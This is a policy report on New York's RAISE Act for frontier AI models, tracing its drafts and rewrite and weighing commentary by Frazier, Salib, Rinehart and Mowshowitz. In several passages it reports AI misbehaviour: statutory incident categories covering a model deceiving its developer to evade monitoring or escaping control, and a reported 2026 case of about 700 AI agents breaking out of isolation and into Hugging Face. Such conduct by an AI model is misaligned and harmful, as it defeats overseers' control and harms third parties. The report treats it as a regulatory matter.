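# Policy analysts' commentary on New York's RAISE Act, 2025–2026

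## The RAISE Act's changing text and the analysts who wrote about it

The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is a New York law requiring companies that train the most powerful artificial intelligence models to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the bill. The legislature passed it in June 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final text covers "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a scale that few companies reach.

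California took up similar legislation before New York did. In September 2024 its governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required yearly audits and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of mass harm. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder law that relies on published safety frameworks and incident reports. New York's bill initially resembled SB 1047, but its final version was close to SB 53. As a result, much of what analysts wrote about it in 2025 concerns clauses that the law no longer contains, and some discusses clauses that had been removed before publication. Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, was a worry in both states.

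### From introduction to rewrite

Bores introduced the Assembly bill on 5 March 2025 and Gounardes the Senate bill on 27 March. When sponsors amend a New York bill, the legislature reprints it with a new letter, so the RAISE Act exists as an original, an "A" print and a "B" print. Open States, a site that tracks legislation, dates the Assembly's A print to 16 May and its B print to 9 June (*Relates to the training and use of artificial intelligence frontier models*, 2025). Its entry for the Senate bill (2025) dates the Senate's A print to 3 June and its B print to 9 June, and shows that both houses passed the B print on 12 June. In this report, "the June text" means the B print, and "the earlier drafts" means the original and A prints.

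The legislature then held the bill for six months and delivered it to the governor on 9 December. Under a New York practice called the chapter amendment, the governor can sign a bill as passed in exchange for the legislature's agreement to pass a second bill changing it. The name comes from the fact that a signed bill becomes a numbered chapter of that year's laws. *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, quotes Hochul as saying, "On the basis of this agreement, I am pleased to sign this bill."

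New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) dates the signing to 19 December. By then, Hochul and the legislative leaders had already agreed to replace the text she signed, so lawyers had to choose which version to explain. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), dated 2 January, opens with a note that it analyses the promised version and that the statute "as literally enacted" still used the old compute-cost thresholds.

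The second bill reached the Assembly on 6 January 2026 and the Senate two days later. It became law on 27 March, according to LegiPlex (2026), a legislative database. It repealed the whole of Article 44-B of the General Business Law, where the RAISE Act sits, and put a new article in its place. It also moved the start date to 1 January 2027. The June text was to take effect ninety days after signing, on 19 March 2026, and Counsel Stack's *New York § 1424* (2026) still shows that date for one of its sections. Read literally, the June text, including its deployment ban, seems to have been in force for eight days before the amendment repealed it. This probably explains some of the disagreement among summaries about when the Act takes effect.

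### What each version required

Summaries also differ on which version passed and whether it contained an audit clause, but the bill texts settle both points. The earlier drafts are the original of 27 March, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), and the A print of 3 June, also from the New York State Senate. The later June text is New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025). The sources for the amended law are the chapter amendment, which Gounardes introduced in the New York State Senate (2026), and the resulting statute. New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026) contains the statute's definitions, and Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (2026) contains its penalties.

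| | Earlier drafts | June text | Amended law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | "Large developers": over $100 million in total compute costs for training frontier models, at least one of them costing over $5 million. Also anyone setting out to train a model that would cross those lines | "Large developers": at least one frontier model and over $100 million in total compute costs | "Frontier developers": anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model above 10^26 operations. Most duties fall only on "large frontier developers", with annual gross revenue above $500 million |
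| Harm threshold | "Critical harm": 100 or more people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damages, through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or through a model's criminal conduct with "limited human intervention" | Same numbers and causes, but the model must act with "no meaningful human intervention" | "Catastrophic risk": more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident with one of three listed causes |
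| Safety plan | Written "safety and security protocol", public with redactions, specific enough for an outsider to check compliance | Written protocol, public with redactions; no such specificity rule | Public "frontier AI framework" that the developer must follow, plus a transparency report for each new model |
| Deployment ban | Yes, where deployment would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yes, in the same words | No |
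| Audits | Yearly, by an independent third party | No | No |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes, for employees, contractors and unpaid advisers; up to $10,000 per employee for each violation | No | No |
| Incident reporting | Within 72 hours, to the attorney general (March) or the state's homeland security division (3 June) | Within 72 hours, to both | Within 72 hours, to a new office in the Department of Financial Services; within 24 hours to a suitable authority if death or serious injury is imminent |
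| Maximum penalties | March: 5% of total compute cost, then 15% for later violations. 3 June: $10 million, then $30 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for failing to file a disclosure statement |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general; the new office handles filings and their penalties |

The amendment that turned the A print into the B print, three days before the vote, removed the audits and the whistleblower section. Hochul's negotiators played no part in this. The amendment also removed a clause telling courts to disregard corporate structures a developer had set up to avoid liability, and the requirement that newcomers write a protocol before training began. It also tightened the test for holding a developer responsible for what somebody else did with its model. In the earlier drafts, it was enough that the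 developer had made the harm "substantially easier or more likely". Under the June text, the developer's activities had to be a substantial factor, the other person's conduct had to be a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence, and the harm had to be one that reasonable precautions could have prevented or mitigated.

The negotiated rewrite removed the June text's ban on deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban also covered a developer's internal use of its own model, except for training, testing and legal compliance. The amended law counts only release to third parties as deployment. For internal use, a large frontier developer must send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk every three months, unless the two agree on another schedule. The one remaining prohibition does not depend on how dangerous a model is. It bars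 a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the office's costs.

The amendments also changed which developers the law covers. The June text based coverage on what a company had spent on compute, the computing power used in training, and counted only final training runs. The amended law uses revenue instead, so a well-funded start-up with few sales could be a large developer under the June text but escape most duties under the amended law. The June text also had a rule for distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one or on its output. It covered the smaller model if the compute for it cost more than $5 million. The amended law has no separate rule for such models. Frontier developers below the revenue threshold must still publish basic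 facts about each model and report serious incidents, but in Public.Law's copy, the penalty section applies only when a *large* frontier developer fails in its duties.

Readers most often go wrong over the definition of catastrophic risk. Some summaries list the casualty figure and the causes as alternatives, as though a model that escapes its developer's control were a catastrophic risk whatever followed. In the statute they are joined. The risk must be foreseeable and material. It must involve more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. And in that incident the model must be doing one of three things:

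- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

A medical chatbot whose bad dosage advice killed sixty patients would pass the first test and, on most readings, fail the second. A model that escaped a test environment with no prospect of mass harm would fail the first and pass the second. The phrase is "more than fifty", so exactly fifty is not enough. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage.

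The duty to report incidents does not always depend on that threshold. Loss of control of a model or theft of its weights (the numerical parameters that training produces) is a "critical safety incident" if it causes a single death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts even without an injury, if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

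The new office has powers that no 2025 version of the bill gave anyone. It may write rules, add reporting requirements and accept an equivalent federal reporting scheme in place of New York's, and from 2028 it must publish a yearly report. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported on its staffing in September. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) covers the opening of registration and a separate enforcement unit. Audits may also return, since Gounardes introduced a bill on third-party verification in the State Senate in May 2026.

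### The commentators and the text each had in hand

Much of the writing about the bill came from parties trying to pass or kill it. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* reports that one of them, the American Innovators Network, signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000. The network is a lobbying group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. This report covers independent bloggers, think-tank researchers and legal writers, and leaves out material from trade associations and campaign groups on either side.

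Kevin Frazier, a fellow in AI and law at the University of Texas, was the first of the main critics to publish. In *Regulatory Misalignment and the RAISE Act*, an article of 3 June for the legal site Lawfare, Frazier (2025) argued for a more centralized approach than state-by-state law. The Senate reprinted the bill that same day. It was fair for Frazier to discuss the audit requirement, since it was in both the March draft and the new print, although it was dropped six days later.

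*Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025), by Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, appeared in City Journal on 11 June, the day before the vote. It correctly placed the bill in committee, but the penalties it gives, 5 to 15 percent of compute cost, come from the March draft. The Senate's 3 June print already had fixed sums of $10 million and $30 million, and the audits the article also discusses were removed on 9 June. The slip is understandable, since op-eds take time to place and the bill changed twice in its last ten days, but the objections to the penalties and audits need checking against the later text. Rinehart's broader complaint, that the model is the wrong place to regulate, does not depend on either clause.

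Zvi Mowshowitz, an independent blogger who writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, went through the bill clause by clause. He seems to have used the B print, because his reading includes the $5 million floor for distilled models, which is not in the definition of a frontier model in the Senate's earlier prints.

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, replied to Frazier in *Why do believers in AI regulation so often oppose targeted AI legislation?* after the legislature had passed the bill and while it awaited the governor's signature. Salib was defending the June text, which had no audits or whistleblower section, while Frazier had criticized a draft with both, so part of their disagreement comes from differences between the two versions.

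The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, objected in *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* that the bill would let the attorney general decide what counts as an unreasonable risk. That objection applied to every 2025 version of the bill but no longer applied after the rewrite.

Writers in 2026 had a more settled text. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* covers the amended law and identifies differences from SB 53, including a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, compared with California's fifteen days. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026) compares New York's statute with those of California and Illinois. By then, New York's law had neither the audits nor the percentage penalties of the draft that Rinehart, also at AEI, had criticised.

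## Vague standards, penalties and enforcement: the critics of mid-2025 and the replies

Frazier called the RAISE Act a case of "regulatory misalignment". In this sense, a law is aligned when its method suits the thing it regulates, its rules are predictable, its enforcement is strong and uniform, and it achieves its purpose. Frazier did not object to the bill's purpose of preventing mass-casualty disasters, but argued that its fines, enforcer, courts, wording and audits would all hinder that purpose.

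Salib (2025) replied to Frazier in Lawfare on 17 June with *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*. He argued that Frazier's points "tip easily into fully general objections" that would count against any law. Every statute has some open-ended words, every regulator is short of money, and any given fine hurts a start-up more than a large company. This reply answers some of the objections well but barely addresses others.

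Part of the dispute was over what kind of law the bill was. Frazier called it a "tort-based liability scheme". Tort law lets an injured person sue whoever caused the injury, and its most common form, negligence, concerns whether the defendant took reasonable care. The label comes from the bill's use of reasonableness, which it took from negligence law and applied before any harm had happened. Frazier argued that people suing over AI would struggle to show that the harm was foreseeable, that the defendant caused it, what the standard of care was, and that the defendant fell below it.

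The label describes the bill's wording better than its enforcement. The attorney general could sue over a missing protocol or a reckless release without showing that anyone had been hurt, which mostly removes the problem of proving causation but still leaves the standard of care to be defined. The June text also expressly ruled out private lawsuits. The print that Frazier seems to have used, which the New York State Senate also adopted on 3 June, had no such sentence, but the only private claim it created was for employees who suffered retaliation. The bill's wording moved closer to tort law after Frazier wrote. The 9 June test for harm done by other people uses "substantial factor" and "alternative design", terms from injury and product-liability cases. No version limited other remedies, so ordinary tort claims remained available.

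### Fines and enforcement

Frazier objected that the fines were too small for some companies and too large for others. A leading lab could treat $10 million as a cost of doing business, while for a smaller one the same sum might be an "existential event". Companies still below the threshold would also spend money preparing to cross it. In his view, this would leave fewer competitors for the labs most likely to build dangerous models. Salib replied that the bill covered only companies with nine-figure compute budgets, and that its capped fines were unlikely to ruin any of them.

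On the largest labs, the figures support Frazier. Suppose a leading lab has annual revenue of $50 billion.

| Maximum fine | Share of $50 billion in revenue | Share for the smallest company covered |
|---|---|---|
| June text, first violation: $10 million | 0.02% | 10% of $100 million in total compute costs |
| June text, later violations: $30 million | 0.06% | 30% of the same |
| Amended law, first violation: $1 million | 0.002% | 0.2% of $500 million in annual revenue |
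| Amended law, later violations: $3 million | 0.006% | 0.6% of the same |

At that rate the lab takes in $10 million in under two hours and $1 million in about ten minutes. The rewrite therefore addressed the part of Frazier's objection that concerned small labs, but it made the other part worse by cutting the penalty to a tenth of its original size.

Salib's point that any fine hurts small companies more is true only of fixed fines. A legislature can scale a penalty to the offender, as the sponsors had done in the March draft. The New York State Assembly's print of that draft capped the fine for a first violation at 5 percent of a company's compute spending, so a company that had spent $100 million would have faced at most $5 million, and one that had spent $5 billion would have faced up to $250 million. Neither Frazier nor Salib discussed the switch to flat caps, though the abandoned clause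 was a fairly good answer to the objection they were arguing over.

The June text let the attorney general seek an injunction as well as fines, and an order to withdraw a model would cost a large lab far more than $30 million. The amended law's penalty section, in the New York State Senate's text, provides only for monetary penalties, although it does not affect remedies under other statutes. Mowshowitz (2025), in *RTFB the RAISE Act*, a post supporting the bill, had already pointed out that the bill's fines would not increase with the damage.

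Frazier also doubted that the attorney general's office had the staff to enforce the law evenly. A short-staffed office might pursue the smallest labs, which have weaker compliance departments, and leave alone the ones with top lawyers. As precedents for the shortage, Frazier cited a European Parliament adviser's doubt that governments in budget crises would pay for AI regulation and a California privacy agency's missed rulemaking deadlines. Salib replied that all regulators have limited resources and may use their discretion well or badly.

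The worry about capacity was reasonable. New York's oversight office got its first full-time employee only in September 2026, Spangler reported, a little over three months before the law takes effect. Attorney General Letitia James announced her enforcement unit on 17 November, about six weeks before that date, according to EconoTimes. The amended law makes large frontier developers pay the Department of Financial Services' costs of administering it, but the payment provision does not refer to the attorney general's lawyers, who would bring the cases.

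The prediction about targets looks weaker. New York has brought no cases yet, but on 16 November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI, which is far from the weakest firm in the field. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) describes a complaint about an attack in July, when some 700 of the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The state alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents of lost control to investigators but disclosed 27 to the public. It is suing under a general law on unfair business practices and the old tort of public nuisance. The penalty is $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so the court orders and surrender of profits the state also seeks probably matter more.

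This is one case in one state, and OpenAI had already admitted in August that its models got past the controls meant to isolate them. A quieter breach by a large lab would be harder to prove. Still, Frazier left out that a famous company's public failure makes an attractive case for an elected official. Enforcement may instead fall short against foreign developers. John Eden, a lawyer at Burgher Gray, argued in January 2026 that New York has no practical way to get records or penalties from a Chinese developer with no presence in the United States, even if New Yorkers use its model.

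### Who decides what is reasonable

The June text required a developer to describe "reasonable protections" that would "appropriately reduce" the risk of critical harm, and banned any release that would create an "unreasonable risk" of it. Judges would have had to decide what these words meant. Frazier, a former clerk at the Montana Supreme Court, argued that state judges get little training in technical subjects, that the first few rulings might rest on a poor understanding of the technology, and that later courts would feel bound to follow them. Researchers and labs had proposed many kinds of safeguard without agreeing on any, and the bill would give courts "the first go" at making some of them legal requirements.

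Salib drew the opposite conclusion from the same lack of agreement. Lawyers distinguish rules, which specify exactly what to do (drive below 50), from standards, which state an aim and leave the rest to judgment (drive safely). A rule is more predictable, but lawmakers must first know what to require. Salib argued that a standard has advantages when nobody yet knows the best precautions, and that this one let companies choose among thousands of possible safeguards.

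Salib's argument is stronger on drafting. A detailed list of safeguards written in 2025 would have become outdated, and Frazier did not offer one. But the advantage of a standard is that its meaning can change as knowledge grows, and Frazier argued that precedent might prevent that. Salib did not answer this by calling the objection general. The risk was probably modest, because the bill covered so few companies that cases would have been rare, and the legislature could have overruled a bad decision. Salib also overstated the companies' freedom when he wrote that they, and not regulators, would decide on safeguards. They would have chosen first, but the attorney general could then have sued on the ground that the choice was not "appropriate", and a court would have made the final decision.

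The deployment ban raised a harder problem. Frazier asked how a lab could establish before release that a model's risk is not unreasonable, when the model may have unexpected properties and interact with other systems in unforeseeable ways. Frazier expected labs to respond with ever-longer test reports, which might amount to "accountability theatre" and would burden medium-sized firms most. Salib did not reply to this point specifically. One possible reply is that reasonableness depends on what a careful developer could have known at the time, so harm that such a developer could not have foreseen is not a breach. The Senate print of the June text only partly supports that reply. It applies the ban whenever deployment "would create" an unreasonable risk, without mentioning what the developer knew or should have known. Its foreseeability test covers harm done by another person, but not harm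 done by a model acting by itself.

Jack Clark of Anthropic, a lab that has generally favored regulation, also found the wording loose, writing that some key definitions were "overly broad/unclear". The Reason Foundation, which quoted his post, objected that officials would make decisions that belonged to elected lawmakers, because the legislature had supplied no examples, metrics or probability thresholds for an unreasonable risk.

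The article is right about the missing thresholds, but its conclusion goes too far. The June text let the attorney general accuse a company of creating an unreasonable risk, but a judge would have decided whether it had. The power to accuse still matters, because companies often settle to avoid a trial. The article is also careless with facts. It gives the threshold for critical harm as serious injury to 100 million people, when the figure was 100. It lists fines of $5 million to $15 million and an annual independent review, but legislators had removed those amounts and the review before the bill passed. It expects public comment during agency rulemaking, but the June text gave no agency the power to make rules.

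The rewrite met most of these objections by changing the standard. The attorney general can now seek a penalty when a large frontier developer breaks its own published framework. Developers know what their own frameworks say, so they have much less reason to complain of vagueness. But a developer can comply by following a weak framework, provided it covers the required topics and the developer makes no misleading statements about risk. The Reason Foundation's worry about delegation applies more to the law now than it did in 2025, since the new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules.

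### Audits and the cost of compliance

Frazier's last objection was that too few people were qualified to carry out the yearly audits. If several states passed similar laws and their courts read them differently, a lab might face a series of auditors, each using different criteria. Salib listed this objection and wrote as if the bill still required the audits, although the sponsors had deleted them eight days before his article appeared. Most laws do not depend on a profession that barely exists, so his general reply is also at its weakest here.

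The question came up again at the federal level in 2026. Cybersecurity Dive reported on a bipartisan House draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, that would require large frontier developers to hire a licensed "independent verification organization". One federal center would run the scheme, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. Having a single center would address the conflicting checklists but would not by itself produce more auditors.

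Rinehart tried to estimate the bill's whole burden by asking leading language models to read it and estimate how many hours of work it would require of a frontier company. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, so even the highest estimate is less than one and a half jobs.

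In a later article, *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill*, Rinehart (2025) also asked the models for wage rates, and the highest blended rate was Gemini's $250 an hour. At that rate, RAISE would cost a company between $267,500 and $702,500 in the first year and between $70,000 and $400,000 in later years. The first-year cost is between 0.3 and 0.7 percent of $100 million, the least that a covered company could have spent on training. If the models' estimates were ten times too low, the top figure would be 7 percent, which a company would notice, though the cost would still be small for a lab that spends billions.

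It is unclear how far the estimates of hours can be trusted. The method dates from March, when Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, asked three models to act as a compliance officer and compared their answers with official estimates. The closest parallel to RAISE was a proposed federal reporting rule for developers of advanced models. The official figure came to 333 hours per company, while ChatGPT estimated 280, Grok 380 and Claude 1,140. Rinehart took the models' generally higher answers as a sign that governments underestimate costs. But the official figures were also guesses, and nobody can tell which were closer without a record of the hours companies actually worked. Rinehart called the estimates "heroic" and did not present them as definitive.

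In the op-ed, Rinehart also argued that the models' disagreement showed how unpredictable the law might be. But the models' estimates for a much simpler reporting rule had differed by a factor of four, so their disagreement may reflect the models more than the bill.

*New York RAISE Act Compliance Analysis*, a Claude answer that somebody shared online, shows how such a number is produced. It may be one of Rinehart's runs, since its upper totals, 2,800 hours for the first year and 1,600 for later years, almost exactly match the top of the published ranges. Its itemized first-year hours add up to between 1,900 and 2,600, but it gives a total of 2,100 to 2,800. For later years, the items add up to between 800 and 1,115 hours, but the stated total is 1,200 to 1,600. About a third of the first-year hours, 650 to 850, are for audits, whistleblower protection and plans written before training, requirements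 that the sponsors removed on 9 June.

The estimate also overstates the law's cost by counting work that companies were already doing. According to the legislature's findings in the amended law, the major developers had voluntarily adopted and published safety frameworks. But the estimate understates the cost by counting only staff time. It leaves out what a company would lose if the deployment ban delayed a model by some months, which for a leading lab could have exceeded all the other costs combined.

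### Models as the point of control

Rinehart's main objection was that the model is the wrong place to prevent harm, a problem that would remain even if compliance cost nothing. Rinehart argued that the real risk with weapons is access to dangerous materials. Training a model to behave well mostly prevents accidents, such as bad advice, and does little against a person determined to misuse it. The op-ed cites the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that people can use even a "safe" model maliciously. Companies were already moving to defenses outside the model, such as content filters, human oversight and real-time monitoring.

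The evidence about determined misuse is a good reason not to rely on training alone, but a weaker reason to oppose this bill, which placed its duties on the developer and left the method open. A safety and security protocol could consist largely of filters and monitoring, so a company using the defenses Rinehart prefers would have complied with the law. The argument is stronger for models whose weights anyone can download, because users can remove the filters, but the developer's decision to release the weights also matters more in that case.

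Controlling materials also does not stop a model from committing crimes by itself, which was the other half of the definition of critical harm. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did not need precursor chemicals, and their developer was testing them at the time, so only the developer could have stopped them beforehand.

### The case for an imperfect bill

Salib was sceptical of AI regulation in general and thought the average AI bill "horrible". But he criticized Frazier and other writers, including Dean Ball and Alan Rozenshtein, for what he saw as a habit of agreeing that catastrophic risk needs a law and then opposing each law that addressed it. He argued that rejecting RAISE in favor of federal action made sense only for someone who could describe a better law and had reason to expect Congress to pass it. If most AI bills are bad, he reasoned, a random one from Congress would probably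 be worse than the one New York had already written.

He saw no such federal law coming. President Trump had revoked the previous administration's order on AI, Vice President Vance had dismissed "hand-wringing about safety", and Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws that included no safety rules. He also argued that RAISE could not create a patchwork of conflicting laws, because no state had yet passed a law on catastrophic AI risk for it to conflict with. Other states might copy it, and if bad laws did multiply, Congress could override them then.

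That last step is the strongest part of the case. Passing the bill left preemption possible, while waiting meant going without whatever protection the law offered as AI changed fast. Frazier's alternative was also thin. It called for federal technical standards, support for safety research, adaptable rules and better auditing practices, although Frazier doubted that the auditors existed. Frazier offered no draft and did not explain who would pass one.

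The argument is less convincing where it rests on a choice between this bill and nothing. The sponsors had already redrafted RAISE twice that spring, and the governor's negotiators later replaced it with a text that neither Salib nor Frazier had seen when they wrote, so criticism could change the bill without defeating it. If other states copied New York, as hoped, they would also copy the bill's mistakes, such as a flat fine equal to two hours of a large lab's revenue.

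## Thresholds, critical harm and incident reports: from Mowshowitz's reading to the rewrite

While Frazier and Salib argued about whether New York should have such a law, Mowshowitz read the newly passed bill to work out what companies would have to do. He called it "centrally a transparency bill". It would require a handful of very large developers to write, publish and follow a safety plan, and to tell the state when something went wrong. He thought this would cost them a tiny fraction of their existing spending, because most already published such plans and would only need to add the tests they intended to run. He strongly supported the bill but thought it was too weak to be enough by itself.

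Mowshowitz was especially impatient with the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, which had called the bill an eviction notice for New York's 9,000 AI start-ups. He replied that none of them would have to do anything, which was almost certainly right given the bill's thresholds.

But Mowshowitz made the bill sound slightly milder than it was. He took "deploy" to mean giving outsiders access to a model, while the June text's definition also included most internal use by the developer, so a lab would have needed its safety plan in place before using a model internally. The June text also contained a duty to implement "appropriate safeguards" and the ban on deployments that created an unreasonable risk, neither of which is a transparency rule. Mowshowitz thought the ban was common sense and moved on. The amended law dropped the ban, so his description fits that law better than it fits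 the bill he was reading.

He also reported a forecast from OpenAI's o3-pro model, which put the bill's chance of becoming law at 65 percent as written and 15 percent with negotiated amendments. The bill became law with negotiated amendments.

### Compute, cost and revenue

Under the June text, an ordinary frontier model had to take more than 10^26 operations to train, and the computing had to cost more than $100 million. The cost covered only the final training run, so failed runs, experiments and salaries did not count. The developer had to price the run at average published cloud rates when training began, so a lab with its own cheap chips could not use its lower costs to stay below $100 million.

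Mowshowitz concluded from estimates by the research group Epoch AI that only one model, xAI's Grok 3, had probably passed 10^26 operations by June 2025. Training runs have grown since then.

A reader of Mowshowitz's post, commenting on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the two tests were joined by "and", so a model trained with 10^26 operations for $99 million would not be covered. The reader added that avoiding coverage this way would get easier as hardware became cheaper. The arithmetic supports this. At $1 per 10^18 operations, 10^26 operations cost $100 million. Above that price, any model that passes the operations test also passes the cost test, but below it, coverage depends on the cost test alone.

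Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. It performs 1.44 × 10^18 operations in that hour, so a run of 10^26 operations costs about $139 million and the model is covered. If the rent falls to $1 an hour, the same run costs about $69 million and the model is not covered. A developer could then use up to 1.44 × 10^26 operations before spending $100 million.

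How much this matters depends on what the threshold is for. The leading labs spend more each year, so their newest models would still have cost more than $100 million, and most of the models that fell below the threshold would have been slightly less advanced. But a model does not become less dangerous because the computing used to train it got cheaper. The amended law drops the cost test and, in the New York State Senate's text, counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the 10^26 operations, along with the original training run.

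The June text's other route covered distilled models above the $5 million floor if the larger model was itself an ordinary frontier model and the smaller one had similar capabilities. Mowshowitz, again relying on o3-pro, thought that probably no existing model met these conditions, except possibly Anthropic's Claude Haiku. The forecast for 2029 was that about six American companies would be training frontier models and about six more would be making distillations above the $5 million floor.

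Those six distillers would probably not have been covered. A company had duties only if it was a "large developer", which required spending more than $100 million in total on frontier models. One ordinary frontier model was enough, since by definition it had to cost that much. A company that only distilled models would have needed about twenty of them, at just over $5 million each, to qualify.

The same point weakens a complaint about the rewrite dropping the distillation rule. In *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*, an article for Transformer, Lapowsky quoted an anonymous source as saying, "They just let China off the hook." The source meant companies like DeepSeek, which reportedly trained its models by distillation. But the June text would have covered DeepSeek only if the company had also spent over $100 million on models that met the definition.

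Another LessWrong commenter worried that an earlier draft, which lacked the $5 million floor, would cover a hedge fund that had spent $100 million on specialized models if an intern then distilled a frontier model for a few hundred dollars. That draft probably wouldn't have covered the fund either, because the $100 million had to be spent on frontier models, at least one of which had to cost more than $5 million.

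The biggest change in which companies the act covers came from replacing the spending threshold with a revenue threshold. In October 2025, Transformer cited Safe Superintelligence, the start-up run by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, as a company that the June text might cover but most of California's SB 53 would not. The company was thought to be doing large training runs without any revenue. The table applies both versions of the act to a similar company and three others.

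| Hypothetical company | June text | Amended law |
|---|---|---|
| No revenue; one $150 million run above 10^26 operations | Large developer, with every duty | Frontier developer, with basic duties and no fines |
| No revenue; three $50 million runs, each above 10^26 operations | Not covered, since no model cost over $100 million | Frontier developer, with basic duties and no fines |
| $600 million revenue; one $80 million run above 10^26 operations | Not covered | Large frontier developer, with every duty |
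| No revenue; one $6 million distillation of a frontier model, below 10^26 operations | The model counts but the company does not | Not covered |

The company with the $150 million run loses most of its duties under the rewrite. The company in the third row gains duties, so the rewrite also widened the law in some cases. As computing gets cheaper, more companies will resemble those in the second and third rows.

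Revenue is easier to check than a developer's own estimate of its computing costs, and using it spares young companies the compliance work that worried Frazier. The amended law also counts affiliates' revenue, so a large company cannot avoid the test by putting its lab in a subsidiary. But revenue is a poor guide to what a model can do. The test also uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a start-up whose sales first pass $500 million in 2027 does not become a large frontier developer until 2028, perhaps well after releasing its most capable model.

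Sales of models raise a similar problem. The June text passed the duties on to anyone who bought all the rights to a frontier model. The amended definition covers whoever trained the model, so it seems to exclude a buyer that trains nothing itself.

### Critical harm and catastrophic risk

The June text limited critical harm to disasters that a developer's frontier model "caused or materially enabled". If another person caused the harm, it counted only if the developer had played a substantial part, the person's conduct was a foreseeable and probable consequence of the developer's, and the harm was preventable. Mowshowitz read these conditions to mean that a developer who triggered the provision had "screwed up".

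Suppose testers at a lab find that a new model will coach a beginner through growing a dangerous bacterium. The lab releases it without the filter they recommended, and a user follows the coaching and makes 150 people seriously ill. This is very likely critical harm, because the coaching was a substantial factor, the testers had foreseen the misuse, and the filter would have blocked it. If the attacker were instead a trained microbiologist who used the model only to correct the English in an order for laboratory equipment, the same number of illnesses from the same kind of weapon would fall outside the definition, because the model would not have been a substantial factor.

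A lab could have disputed the word "probable" even in the first case. A lab with hundreds of millions of users can foresee that somebody will try to build a weapon, yet argue that a successful attack was never a probable result of releasing the model. A court might have answered that the testers' warning was enough. The looser test in the earlier drafts avoided this question.

In summarizing the conduct the definition covered, Mowshowitz mistakenly wrote that the act had to be autonomous, or involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or be a crime. He had quoted the text correctly a few lines earlier. If no such weapon was involved, the text required the model to act with no meaningful human intervention *and* do something that would be a crime if a human did it.

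The difference is large for cybercrime. If a criminal directs a model through each stage of an attack that costs hospitals $2 billion, Mowshowitz's summary would include the attack because it is a crime, but the June text would exclude it because a human was in charge throughout. The June text would also exclude the same loss if an autonomous agent caused it through an innocent mistake, because the crime had to require intent, recklessness or gross negligence.

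The amended law replaces "critical harm" with "catastrophic risk", which is broader in some ways. A biological weapon attack that kills seventy people meets its casualty threshold but not the June text's. A model that evades its developer's control can qualify even if it commits no crime. The amended law also drops the three conditions about other people's conduct and requires only that the model would "materially contribute" to the harm.

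The amended law is narrower in other respects. All the harm must come from a single incident, and for autonomous conduct the law now lists cyberattacks and a few other offenses instead of referring broadly to crimes. It excludes risks from information that is publicly available in much the same form, and from lawful federal government activity. The human-directed attack on hospitals is still not covered unless the model also evades control.

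The new definition also has a smaller role in the law. Critical harm limited which models a company could deploy, while its replacement, catastrophic risk, mainly determines what a developer's published framework must discuss and which incidents the developer must report.

### Incident reports

The June text required a developer to report a "safety incident" within 72 hours of learning of it, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that it had happened. Apart from critical harm itself, an incident had to be one of four kinds:

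- a model acting autonomously, other than at a user's request;
- theft, escape, malicious use or unauthorized access involving its weights;
- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls;
- unauthorized use of the model.

It also had to provide "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm.

Opponents said the 72-hour deadline would distract companies from dealing with the incident. Mowshowitz replied that 72 hours was the usual standard for cybersecurity breaches, and wrote a sample report to show how little the bill required. In the first sentence, the company gives a date and reports that someone gained unauthorized access to its frontier model. In the second, it says this makes it more worried about future unauthorized access.

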